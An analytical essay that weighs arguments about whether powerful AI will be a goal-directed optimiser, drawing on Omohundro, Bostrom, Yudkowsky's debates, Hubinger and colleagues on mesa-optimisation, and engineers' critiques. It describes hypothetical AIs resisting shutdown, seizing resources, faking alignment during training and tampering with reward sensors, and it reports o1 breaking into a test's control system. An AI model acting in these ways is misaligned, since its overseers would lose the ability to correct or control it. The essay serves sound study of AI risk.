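# Must powerful AI be a goal-directed optimiser? The argument from how AI systems are built

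## What it means to call a machine a goal-directed optimiser

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous start by describing a machine that has a goal, compares the actions open to it, and takes whichever one serves the goal best. Some researchers expect any sufficiently powerful AI to be an optimiser of this kind; others answer that nobody builds such machines. Both positions came up in a conversation on 27 October 2013 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two young scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In the summary that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky holds that building a very powerful AI involves the AI performing goal-directed optimisation on itself, while Steinhardt and Amodei find a system that only answers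 questions relatively plausible. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, written more than a decade later, Amodei, by then a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, still objected to the assumption that AI models must pursue one narrow goal, though he accepted a more moderate version of the worry.

### Objectives, rewards and policies

An objective is any quantity that scores outcomes or outputs, whether or not the system represents it. For a route planner, the objective is usually minutes of travel. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that a system uses to turn what it observes into actions. For example, "if the room is below 20 degrees, switch on the boiler" is a complete policy for a thermostat.

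Engineers write some policies by hand, but most modern systems learn theirs. Pretraining adjusts a model until it predicts large amounts of existing text or other data well, so that after the words "the capital of France is" the model gives "Paris" a high probability. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts and receives a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. For example, a chess program might play a million games, receiving 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, while the algorithm strengthens whatever led to wins.

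A utility function, a concept from economics, assigns a number to each possible outcome. The numbers represent someone's preferences among outcomes and among gambles on them. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, introduces the idea with a chess-playing machine whose owners also want it to play draughts, so it has to weigh one game against the other. The value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If a win at chess is worth 10 to the machine, a win at draughts 4, and anything else 0, then an even chance of winning at chess is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the machine prefers it to a certain win at draughts.

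Reward and utility are easy to confuse because both are numbers where higher is better. During training, an algorithm uses reward to alter the system. A utility function describes what the finished system prefers, if its preferences are orderly enough for such a function to exist. The definitions don't require a system's utility function to match the reward used to train it.

### The standard model

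In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell calls the usual textbook picture the standard model: people define the objective, and the machine finds a way to achieve it. He traces it to an old view of rational action. Aristotle held that we deliberate about means and take the end as fixed. Antoine Arnauld added in 1662 that under uncertainty one should maximise the expected value of the outcome, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory an axiomatic basis. AI researchers adopted this standard when the field began in the 1940s and 1950s, and counted a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives.

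Russell gives two instances. Designers can hand a problem-solving program a cost function and a test for when it has reached the goal, and the program finds the cheapest sequence of actions that gets there. Or they can give an RL system a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system then learns a policy that maximises the expected value of

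r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

Russell himself thinks the model is an unworkable foundation for further progress, because it needs people to write a fixed objective in advance, and they can seldom do this completely and correctly. He proposes a machine that starts out uncertain about what humans prefer and learns it from their behaviour. Its sole objective is still to maximise the realisation of those preferences, so it is as much an optimiser as the machine he rejects.

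The standard model does not specify what happens inside the machine. A least-cost problem solver compares sequences of actions each time someone gives it a problem. An RL system may make no such comparisons after training, and its policy could be a long list of reflexes that happened to earn reward.

### Four claims in one word

Calling a system an optimiser can therefore mean any of four things:

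1. An optimisation process produced the system.
2. The system searches among options while it runs.
3. It scores outcomes in the world beyond its task.
4. It is a maximiser, meaning that it pursues one stable objective and has no point at which it has enough.

"Goal-directed" is a looser term. A goal-directed system chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects, and changes its actions when circumstances change. A route planner that recalculates after a missed turn is goal-directed in this sense, but only within its map, and it is far from being a maximiser.

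*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which is a product of optimisation because a person searched through possible objects for one that would keep water in a bottle, but is not an optimiser because it does no searching itself. Hubinger and colleagues think the same is generally true of neural networks that classify images. On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal algorithm, not its behaviour. If two chess programs always play the same moves, but one looks them up in a stored table and the other calculates them by search, only the second is an optimiser.

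Language models are a more contested case. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe them, before any RL, as dynamical systems (systems whose next state follows from the present one by a fixed rule) and say that developers have to train them to act as optimisers. This is a premise of the paper, not a finding. Hubinger and colleagues allow for an exception, since a sufficiently expressive network could in principle learn to run its own search.

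A program can search without considering the wider world. During the 2013 meeting Amodei described Google Maps as running A*, a standard method that finds a route by extending the most promising partial routes first. The program searches, but it compares only paths on a map, not actions such as widening a road or persuading other drivers to stay at home. In the transcript that MIRI (2014) released, Amodei said he could hardly imagine a system that did not at some level consider alternatives, score them and choose. Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong test, and that what mattered was whether the system scored "consequentialist things", meaning courses of action judged by their effects. He accepted that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was harmless because it modelled only the chessboard.

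*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) describes a chess robot that needs computing resources to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. It therefore develops the subgoals of getting more of both, and ends up breaking into computers and robbing banks. To do this, the robot must have actions away from the chessboard among its options, and a model of the world good enough to connect a bank robbery with a won game. Deep Blue had no such options and no such model. The robot illustrates Omohundro's general thesis in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who set out to make the thesis more rigorous in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the existing arguments intuitively compelling but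 primarily philosophical.

Finally, a system can pursue outcomes in the world without being a maximiser. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The range starts with an ordinary thermostat, moves to one that also controls the windows, and ends with a machine that upgrades the house, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire to maintain the temperature. No physical system reaches the far end, because always choosing the action with the highest utility is computationally intractable. Grace calls systems that push towards goals without being utility maximisers "pseudo-agents". She imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts competently but never builds nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because nobody designed it to behave that way.

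People who expect AI to be an optimiser accept this distinction too. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, an essay from that side, grants that an AI can be partly goal-oriented without being maximally so. They disagree with the critics about whether such a system would remain only partly goal-oriented. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought a maximiser could begin as "a big soup of heuristics" and later transform itself into something with a utility function. Steinhardt and Amodei told him they disagreed.

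### Four familiar systems

| | Product of optimisation | Searches while running | Scores outcomes beyond its task | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, by its designers | No | No | No |
| Route planner | Yes, by its engineers | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Partly, by founders and competition | Yes | Yes | Only in simplified models |
| Person | Yes, by evolution | Yes, some of the time | Yes | No |

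A thermostat compares one reading with one setting and stops when they agree. Even so, *The Road to Wanting* counts thermostats and amoebas among the things that show "wantlike" behaviour, which it treats as integral to steering the world successfully. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hubinger and colleagues use a different standard and would not call a device an optimiser unless it searches internally, however well it steers. Much of the argument about whether AI "has goals" mixes the two usages.

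A company does search, because its managers compare budgets and plans. It also considers more than its product, since lobbying a regulator or buying a rival can raise profits too. Economists often model a company as a profit maximiser, but real firms don't fit that model neatly, and neither do people. Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals and other non-human beings, well-known humans and organisations, some by intelligence and others by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were judged less coherent. These rankings are impressions, and a more intelligent entity may simply do more things that an onlooker could find inconsistent, but they do count against assuming that intelligence makes an entity a maximiser.

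The objective that shaped a system can differ from the objective the system pursues. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with human evolution, though only as an analogy. To a first approximation, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet some people decide not to have children.

### Explicit and implicit goals

An explicit goal is an objective represented inside a system, which the system consults when it chooses. An implicit goal is a purpose evident from what the system does and why people built it, but not represented inside it. Most systems have both. A digital thermostat stores a target of 20 degrees and compares it with the room temperature, so that goal is explicit even though the device never searches among possible actions. The household's comfort is only an implicit goal. A route planner has an explicit goal of minimising travel time, but it doesn't represent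 the driver's reason for going. A company may write a profit target into its annual plan and also habitually avoid price wars, though no document mentions this habit. A person can consciously train for a marathon and also have a sweet tooth, which once helped people get nutrition without their aiming to.

Implicit goals can still explain behaviour. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, begins with a complaint that the philosopher Daniel Dennett heard a chess programmer make about a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Nothing in the program represented that aim. To show how the habit could arise, Cummins imagines that the program looks at its weakest pieces first and considers a stronger piece only when no weaker one has an acceptable move. He also imagines that its scoring favours aggressive moves, because the programmer was thinking of the middle game.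 Few opening moves are aggressive enough to score well, so the program soon runs out of acceptable moves for its weaker pieces and turns to the queen. The habit could also depend partly on the opponents, if strong players keep answering the program's opening in a way that leaves only the queen to protect the knights.

Cummins also distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. For example, one system for diagnosing broken appliances might hold the belief that an unplugged appliance will not start, and reason from this to checking the plug. Another might only execute the instruction to check the plug whenever an appliance does not start. The two behave alike on ordinary appliances. But if both are told that an appliance runs on a battery, only the first can infer that the check is pointless, because the second contains nothing that this information could revise.

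Grace describes a household robot of the executing kind, made of very many if–then reflexes ("if body is in hallway, move North") that together keep a house tidy. Tidiness is its purpose in every practical sense. But no part of it searches for ways to make the house tidier, so Grace would not expect it to find strange new ways to tidy, or to tidy reliably in situations its reflexes do not cover.

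The classic risk arguments, from Omohundro's onwards, apply only to a system that searches while it runs and scores outcomes in the world beyond its task. Their strongest conclusion, that almost any goal would lead the system to seize every resource within reach, holds only if the system is also a maximiser.

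## The case that powerful AI will be a goal-directed optimiser

People who expect powerful AI to search for ways of changing the world give three main arguments. Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom start with a machine that already has a goal and work out what else it would pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from the difficulty of the work that people want AI to do. Hubinger and colleagues ask what kind of system training is likely to produce.

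### The argument from instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, are useful for many different final goals. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrated it with a chess machine. A machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play once somebody turns it off, so it should try to stop people turning it off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this argument, but that some members of his audiences had stood up and screamed.

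One can set out the argument of his 2008 paper in five steps:

1. A sufficiently advanced AI has goals and acts in the world to achieve them.
2. It will achieve them better if it understands and improves itself, so it will tend to do both.
3. A system that improves itself has reason to clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function.
4. Whatever the utility function rewards, the system will usually get more of it by staying switched on, keeping the function unchanged and controlling more resources.
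5. The system will therefore tend to do all of these unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency.

Omohundro assumes almost nothing about architecture, and means his argument to cover both neural networks and theorem provers. But he does assume a goal, because he counts a system as an AI only if it has goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. This definition already includes much of what critics dispute. Step 3 then moves from a system with goals to one with a utility function. It relies on theorems about consistent choice and applies only to systems that can change themselves.

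Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but avoided the word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one helps with many human goals. He combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be extremely good at all three and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

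Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent achieve most final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring more resources. They don't always help. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent might change its final goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. If competitors already hold everything within reach, a latecomer may gain nothing by trying to expand. Bostrom expects unlimited expansion mainly from a superintelligent agent with mature technology and no serious rivals.

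Even a modest goal could lead such an agent to expand. Bostrom's example is an expected-utility maximiser whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose its utility is 1 if 32 good paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, and that after making them it is 99.99% sure it has succeeded. Its expected utility is then 0.9999. If a better scanner would raise its confidence to 99.999%, building the scanner would raise its expected utility by 0.00009. The agent cares about nothing else, so it builds the scanner for even this tiny gain, and then builds a better one. An agent that stopped at 99.99% when it could do better would not be maximising expected utility.

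Bostrom allows for an "optimization process" that has nothing resembling beliefs or desires, but he requires a final goal that connects with how the system makes decisions. He doesn't argue that AI development will produce such a goal. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his book *Superintelligence*, reads him as supposing that programmers could give an AI stable, overriding final goals, and emphasises the word "could". The orthogonality thesis in the 2012 paper is also about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are logically possible. Bostrom's only forecast on this point is that an AI whose one goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values.

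The argument's weak point is the starting goal. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space on which its programmers defined it. No position on the board corresponds to a pulled plug, so an ordinary chess program such as Deep Blue can't score that event, however deeply it searches. Omohundro's robot, however, isn't confined to the board.

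A defender can reply that nobody fears chess programs, and that an AI able to run a laboratory would need a model of a world in which people can switch it off. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what difficult work requires, and it doesn't follow from instrumental convergence.

### The argument from hard problems

Yudkowsky has tried to supply it, most fully in a series of online conversations that MIRI published. In the first of these, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated for two days in September 2021. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any of his replies his main argument, because he had fitted them to Ngo's questions. Together they come to something like this:

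1. Some valuable tasks succeed only if a long series of actions fits together, and almost every possible series fails.
2. The world is too complicated for anyone to write down the right action for every situation in advance.
3. Whatever solves such tasks reliably must therefore select actions by where they lead.
4. A system that can do this for one difficult task is close to being able to do it for others, including tasks that nobody gave it.
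5. Strong selection of this kind is dangerous whether or not the system has anything like a human desire.

A task with 30 steps and 10 options at each step illustrates the first premise. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences of actions. If a million of them work, a random choice succeeds about once in 10²⁴ attempts, so luck can't explain why a system usually succeeds.

Yudkowsky defended the second premise when Ngo suggested that following rules might come as naturally to a mind as pursuing outcomes. He argued that a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer because even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour in a complicated world. An official who understands the goal can work out what to do in a new situation, whereas a rulebook needs another rule. Ngo agreed with this, but he had meant only that a high-level goal such as obedience might be as natural for a mind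 as a goal such as making paperclips.

Yudkowsky offered a behavioural test for the third premise in a 2022 conversation with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Alexander had asked why GPT-2, an early language model, didn't count as having the goal of imitating text. Yudkowsky compared it to a blender, which may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. If a blender rejected oranges, pushed itself off the counter, opened the fridge, found apples and blended them, and did this in several different houses, he would say that something in it was aiming at blended apples. It would be reaching the same result from different starting points, which is very unlikely unless something is steering it.

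By this standard, he judged GPT-2 far less goal-directed than a person. He judged AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, more goal-directed than people are most of the time, because so much of its play comes from searching through possible moves, although its goal concerned only Go.

Something can pass the test without searching when it acts. Ngo asked which part of a cat does the searching when it catches a mouse. Yudkowsky answered that there might be no such part. When a cat misses a mouse, the failure adjusts small pieces of its brain, which the cat later uses like entries in a table. These pieces all push towards catching mice because past success and failure shaped them. He also imagined a mindless time machine that emits whatever signals will lead to more paperclips. He would fear it at least as much as a paperclip-making superintelligence.

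This broad usage makes the third premise hard to deny but also weakens it. A system that learned its responses years ago can look goal-directed in familiar situations without being able to invent a new way to escape control. The argument needs tasks so unfamiliar that stored responses are not enough and the system has to search while it runs. Yudkowsky has tasks like this in mind, such as designing tiny machines that no human could design.

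The fourth premise is that an AI that can do one kind of difficult work will probably be able to do other kinds too. Yudkowsky compared such an AI to a system that learns to drive red cars. Someone could in principle build one that can't drive blue cars, but the first one that training finds probably can. He thought the abilities used in science are similarly close to those used in manipulating people. He allowed that a program might become superhuman at proving formal theorems without being an agent. He also considered an AI that designs tiny machines by relying on many shallow, memorised patterns, without ever learning to think about people, to be among the more plausible "miracles" that could save humanity, though he didn't expect it.

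Ngo cited GPT-3 as evidence that a system can reason about many subjects without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky agreed that it wasn't much of an agent, but thought this was because it relied on shallow patterns, and he suspected that larger models of the same kind would not reach human-level generality on their own. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning to language models, so the strength of later models doesn't cleanly test his prediction.

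#### Planning without wanting

Ngo's most important objection was that a planner need not want its plans to succeed. For example, an AI might only write plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that this would make little difference. If a superintelligence designs a dangerous molecule, he argued, it hardly matters whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email, because the person can't fully check the plan they are carrying out.

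Ngo then refined his example to a planner that receives a description of an imaginary situation and a goal, and returns a plan that would achieve the goal there. It isn't trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that this was coherent, and that such a planner would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he doubted that training for good plans would produce one, and he pointed out that a user could make it dangerous by describing the real world and carrying out the plan it returned. Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be enough to kill them if the system could design deadly machines.

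In November, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed the same objection with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Shah already agreed that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences. He asked whether Yudkowsky or Soares, if they were much more intelligent, could write a plan to help an alien civilisation while accepting the aliens' corrections. Soares said he would be able to but would not be motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger then depends on bad motivation, and that it was unclear why a well-motivated planner should be so hard to get. Soares granted that a powerful optimiser that only produced plans for pursuing a given goal while accepting correction would mostly solve the problem, but said that "aiming the powerful optimizer is the hard bit".

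Soares concedes in his answer that hard problems may require search but don't determine what the search is for, and that a planner could in principle score plans by whether people understand and approve of them. Yudkowsky would say that such a planner still selects for an outcome, approval, and may get it by deceiving people. The case against Shah then depends on what objective training would give the system.

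### The argument from selection

Hubinger and colleagues consider how a system could come to search when nobody programmed it to. They call the training process the base optimiser, and a trained system that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser. The argument has four steps:

1. Training keeps changes that raise the score, whatever mechanism lies behind them.
2. If the tasks are varied enough, one general search procedure scores higher than a separate trick for each task.
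3. Training on varied tasks will therefore tend to produce a search procedure.
4. Training scores what the system does, not the objective that its search uses, so the two objectives can differ.

A simple model in their paper illustrates the second step. Suppose training can supply a total amount of optimisation P, and has to prepare the system for N situations that each need a different policy. It can spend x of the total on building a search procedure and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

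(P − x)/N + f(x)

where f(x) is the optimisation that the search procedure supplies each time it runs. Say that P is 1,000, and that a search procedure costs 400 to build and supplies 20. With 10 situations, training without search gives each one 1,000/10 = 100, whereas training with search gives 600/10 + 20 = 80, so search isn't worth building. With 1,000 situations, training without search gives each one only 1, and training with search gives 0.6 + 20 = 20.6. Variety makes search pay.

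The model leaves out the time search takes whenever the system runs. Hubinger and colleagues accept that pressure for quick answers would favour systems that don't search. They claim only that some conditions make mesa-optimisers more likely, not that training must produce them.

#### A maze

Imagine that developers train a network on thousands of mazes. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. Every exit is green, and nothing else in the training mazes is. Suppose the network learns this procedure:

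1. List the squares within one step, then those within two steps, and so on.
2. Stop listing at the first green square.
3. Walk the route that leads to it.

This is a genuine search, and it works in mazes that were not used in training, but it looks for a green square rather than the exit. In every training maze, the exit is the only green square. Searching for green therefore produces the same routes and earns the same reward as searching for the exit, so the reward gives the training algorithm no basis for preferring a search for the exit. The network may well end up searching for green if colour is easier to learn.

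In a new maze, the exit is grey and nine steps to the right, and a green plant pot is four steps to the left. The network's search reaches the pot on its fourth round and stops. The network walks to the pot, and if someone blocks the corridor, it finds another way there.

| What the network learned | Training mazes | New maze, green exit | New maze, grey exit and green pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of turns for each training maze | Reaches exit | Gets lost | Gets lost |
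| Search for the exit | Reaches exit | Reaches exit | Reaches exit |
| Search for green | Reaches exit | Reaches exit | Walks to the pot |

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of making the learned objective match the training objective. They also describe a worse failure, deceptive alignment, in which a system with a different objective behaves well during training to stop training from changing that objective. This requires much more than the maze network has. The system must have an objective that covers what happens after the current round of training, represent the fact that training could change that objective, and predict that the threat of change will eventually end.

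A mismatch does little harm while the system stays in the conditions it trained in. Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed an AI trained to collect achievements in the video game Minecraft. Yudkowsky expected its plans to match the rewarded achievements fairly well, because training would expose and correct errors that mattered in the game. He worried instead about work that developers can't rehearse safely, where the first serious error could be fatal.

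#### The 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares combine the argument from hard problems with the argument from selection. Developers train a modern AI without designing its inner workings. They argue that training it to succeed at difficult tasks strengthens whatever makes it persist and find ways round obstacles. The resulting AI would then behave as though it wants things, whether or not it feels anything, and its goals may be only loosely related to what the developers trained for.

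One of their examples is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 by asking it to break into computers and retrieve secret files. One target machine wasn't running because of an error. The model found a way into the system that controlled the test machines, started the missing target and had it print out the file. This is close to the blender that goes looking for apples. It is good evidence that a trained system can search flexibly for a way to complete a task and may use a method its testers didn't expect. But the testers had supplied the goal, and the episode doesn't show that the model had a goal that lasted beyond the task.

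#### Does training pay for goals in the wider world?

Ngo proposed judging what training would build by comparing how much extra reward different skills would earn. Suppose an AI is rewarded for designing tiny machines. If starting to model people would earn it very little extra reward compared with getting better at the engineering, training would do little to favour a system that makes plans about people. He similarly argued that a system trained only on short tasks may lack the memory and persistence it would need to pursue anything for a month.

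Yudkowsky replied that evolution favoured ancestors who chipped flint axes and outwitted one another, and the resulting abilities turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. Ngo thought this depended on a special feature of evolution, the genetic bottleneck. Parents can't pass on what they know through their genes, so each child has to learn it again, which makes a general ability to learn very valuable. A neural network, however, keeps what it learns from one stage of training to the next.

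When he spoke to Alexander, Yudkowsky estimated the size of the bottleneck. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. If 90% of that is junk and a tenth of the rest describes the brain's wiring, only 7.5 megabytes are left to set up a brain with 100 trillion connections. He used this to explain why training a neural network on human experience wouldn't reproduce human morality. But if the bottleneck makes evolution a poor guide to the values that training will produce, it also makes evolution a weaker guide to the abilities. Yudkowsky has separate evidence that skills generalise, since GPT-3 coped with more subjects than even he had expected from so simple a design. He agreed, though, that GPT-3 wasn't much of an agent, so its performance does little to support his claims about goals.

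Shah expected training to find general planning eventually, but he didn't see why it should fail to find acceptable goals as well. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Soares answered that training constantly teaches good planning because every difficult task rewards it, whereas human values have no simple definition and most tasks don't depend on them. Shah replied that the text language models learn to predict implicitly contains a great deal of information about human values, and that training on people's judgements is also fairly close to training on values. He thought such training might or might not carry over to more powerful systems, and he couldn't see what justified near-certainty that it would fail.

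Yudkowsky's confidence came partly from MIRI's failed attempts to describe an AI that maximises expected utility and lets people shut it down, but doesn't try to make them shut it down. These failures are some evidence that accepting correction is hard to combine with maximising expected utility, but they are relevant to trained systems only if training makes those systems something like maximisers.

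### Which claims the arguments would establish

The argument for instrumental convergence would not establish any of the four claims people can make by calling a system an "optimiser", because it assumes a system that already searches and already scores outcomes in the wider world. The exception is Omohundro's argument that a self-improving system will come to have a utility function, which he offers as a reason to expect maximisers.

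If the argument from hard problems succeeded, it would show that an AI able to solve unfamiliar problems searches while it runs. For problems in the physical or social world, the AI would also have to score outcomes there. Whether it would score outcomes beyond its task depends on the premise about breadth, which Yudkowsky supports with an example about red and blue cars.

The argument from selection starts from the premise that optimisation produced the system, which nobody disputes for a trained network. If the argument succeeds, it shows that the system searches. It would also show that the search extends to outcomes beyond the task, but only for systems that train on varied work in the wider world and apply what they learn there to new situations. The maze network searches, but nothing outside the maze affects its choices.

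Neither of these arguments shows that the system is a maximiser. The maze network stops when it reaches the pot, and nothing in its training would make it do more. Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps going only because he stipulated that it maximises expected utility.

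## The case from how AI systems are built, with Deep Blue and Watson

Critics who build AI systems tend to start somewhere else, with how engineers put a working system together.

These critics say that the risk scenarios describe a machine that maximises a reward or a utility function, and that engineers don't build machines like that. Engineers divide a task into parts, write or train a component for each part, test the components and join them up. The system's goal is implicit in which components they chose and how they connected them, and no central component holds the goal and directs the rest. If powerful systems are built in the same way, a theory of reward maximisers will predict their behaviour badly.

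Most of this describes engineering practice, which anyone can check against a real system. The "if" in the last sentence is a forecast. It could fail if engineers change how they build, or if a collection of parts ends up searching for ways to change the world even though nobody wrote a part to do that.

The complaint is older than today's language models. World of Weird Things' *why training a.i. isn't like training your pets* (2011), a blog post about a paper from the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), objected that the institute's writers mostly produced philosophical treatises full of metaphors, some of which treated AI as a black box with inputs and outputs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote a post titled "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat". In reply, MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised Brooks for dispelling myths about current research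 but said his post hardly addressed Bostrom's ideas. It suggested that people who test edge-detection algorithms, which find outlines in images, all day are tempted to interpret every claim about AI in terms of that work. That may be true of some engineers, but it doesn't answer their objections.

The philosopher John Searle made an objection that is easy to confuse with this one. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes him as writing that superintelligent computers have, literally speaking, no motivation and no agency. Searle would say the same of a machine that was turning the planet into paperclips. The engineers' claim is about what systems will do, whether or not they literally want anything.

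### The 2013 conversation

Steinhardt and Amodei made much of the engineering case to Yudkowsky in October 2013. In the transcript MIRI released, Amodei starts with perception. He imagines Google selling a vision module good enough to fly a plane or guide a robot. Nobody can see exactly how the module classifies things, but he doubts that an AI containing it would have to be dangerous. He asks whether Yudkowsky is imagining someone putting 80 modules together "like Legos", and at what level the system's overall goals begin to matter.

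MIRI's side largely accepted the critics' description of how people would build AI, but disagreed about what such a system would turn into. Yudkowsky distinguished parts that form beliefs from parts that choose actions, and said he would be basically happy to put a well-understood vision algorithm into an AI that had to be safe. He worried about parts that produce policies directly, above all policies for how the system changes itself. His colleague Muehlhauser said the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms.

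Steinhardt thought an AI system's untidiness would help. He said that hardly any decision in the brain comes from a single place, and that the rest of the brain keeps working if you cut out a part. He also argued that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked the last 10,000 times would be unsafe and wouldn't function, because the world changes all the time and the system couldn't cope. Yudkowsky replied that becoming superintelligent would change far more things at once than any earlier test had.

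His example was an AI that makes people happy while that is the only way it can make them smile. Later it finds a way to produce smiles directly and stops making people happy. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI. Amodei found it strangely written, since the programmers had given it a detailed model of what makes people smile and then a very brittle goal. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers hadn't known what its goal was and had only a record of its good behaviour.

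The two sides were picturing different ways of building a machine. Amodei is right to ask why competent people would write such a bad goal, if programmers write the goal. But if they train a system and judge it by its results, it can end up with a goal that nobody chose.

Amodei also suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would fail early, because they would misunderstand the world before they could do much to it. An AI developed in a video game, for example, might break out and find that it had the physics wrong. He thought safety and working properly might therefore go together. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but argued that an unsafe AI can still work. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which the system can notice and correct. If a tenth of its utility function is wrong, no prediction fails, and nothing prompts a correction. This is a good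 reply about the system's own learning, but it leaves out the engineers, who can notice that a product is doing something they dislike even when its predictions are perfect.

Yudkowsky offered Deep Blue as an example of a capable machine that reasons in an alien way. It had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, without reasoning anything like he did. Steinhardt pointed out that people were still pretty confident it wouldn't create an army of nanorobots. Yudkowsky replied that it modelled only the chessboard and wasn't powerful enough to reason beyond it. Amodei doubted that it was so alien. He said one could look at its tree of moves and see what it predicted and how it would respond.

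A little later Steinhardt remarked that it might matter whether one assumed that an AI maximises a utility function. Yudkowsky replied with his remark about the soup of heuristics that turns itself into a maximiser. By then he was talking about AI in general, not Deep Blue. The conversation moved on to transparency before anyone had described how the soup would become a maximiser. Some part of it would have to be able to rewrite the rest, and would have to select rewrites that make the system more consistent. Yudkowsky expected AI to help design itself, so he had a reason to think such a part would exist, but he gave no reason why a part that improves code should also give the whole system a single goal.

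Near the end they discussed a shutdown button. Yudkowsky asked for an example of an agent that can modify itself, reasons about consequences, and still keeps the button working. Steinhardt suggested running any algorithm inside a program that reads an input every thousand instructions or so and stops if the input is a 1. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting. He said this was a property of the machine the mind runs on, and the mind would build itself another machine without that property as soon as it could.

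Steinhardt then said that the phrase "rational agent" worried him because it brought in strong assumptions about what an AI would look like, and he disagreed with them. He thought classical decision theory was a bad framework for AI. Yudkowsky called the assumptions very mainstream and added that the agent needn't maximise expected utility exactly. Steinhardt treats the stop signal as part of the system, at least in the easy version of the problem, while Yudkowsky takes the system to be whatever is behind the signal and has reasons to get round it. The critics dispute whether there is any such thing behind the signal, so Yudkowsky's objection to the wrapper can't settle the question.

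### Loosemore on reinforcement learning

Richard Loosemore, who says he does a lot of work on AI safety, made a narrower and angrier version of the critique in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* He argues that the popular risk scenarios all depend on the bad assumption that AI will be built with RL controlling the whole mind. He accepts RL in small circuits, where the reward is clear and the behaviour is short, but objects to it as the global controller of a system whose actions may take years.

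Loosemore takes his example from a passage by Karnofsky. DeepMind built a program that learns to play Atari games by maximising the score. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a much more capable learner that isn't confined to a game, and points out that it could maximise its reward by altering its own reward sensor and then preventing anyone from changing it back. Loosemore objects to extrapolating from the Atari program to this more capable learner.

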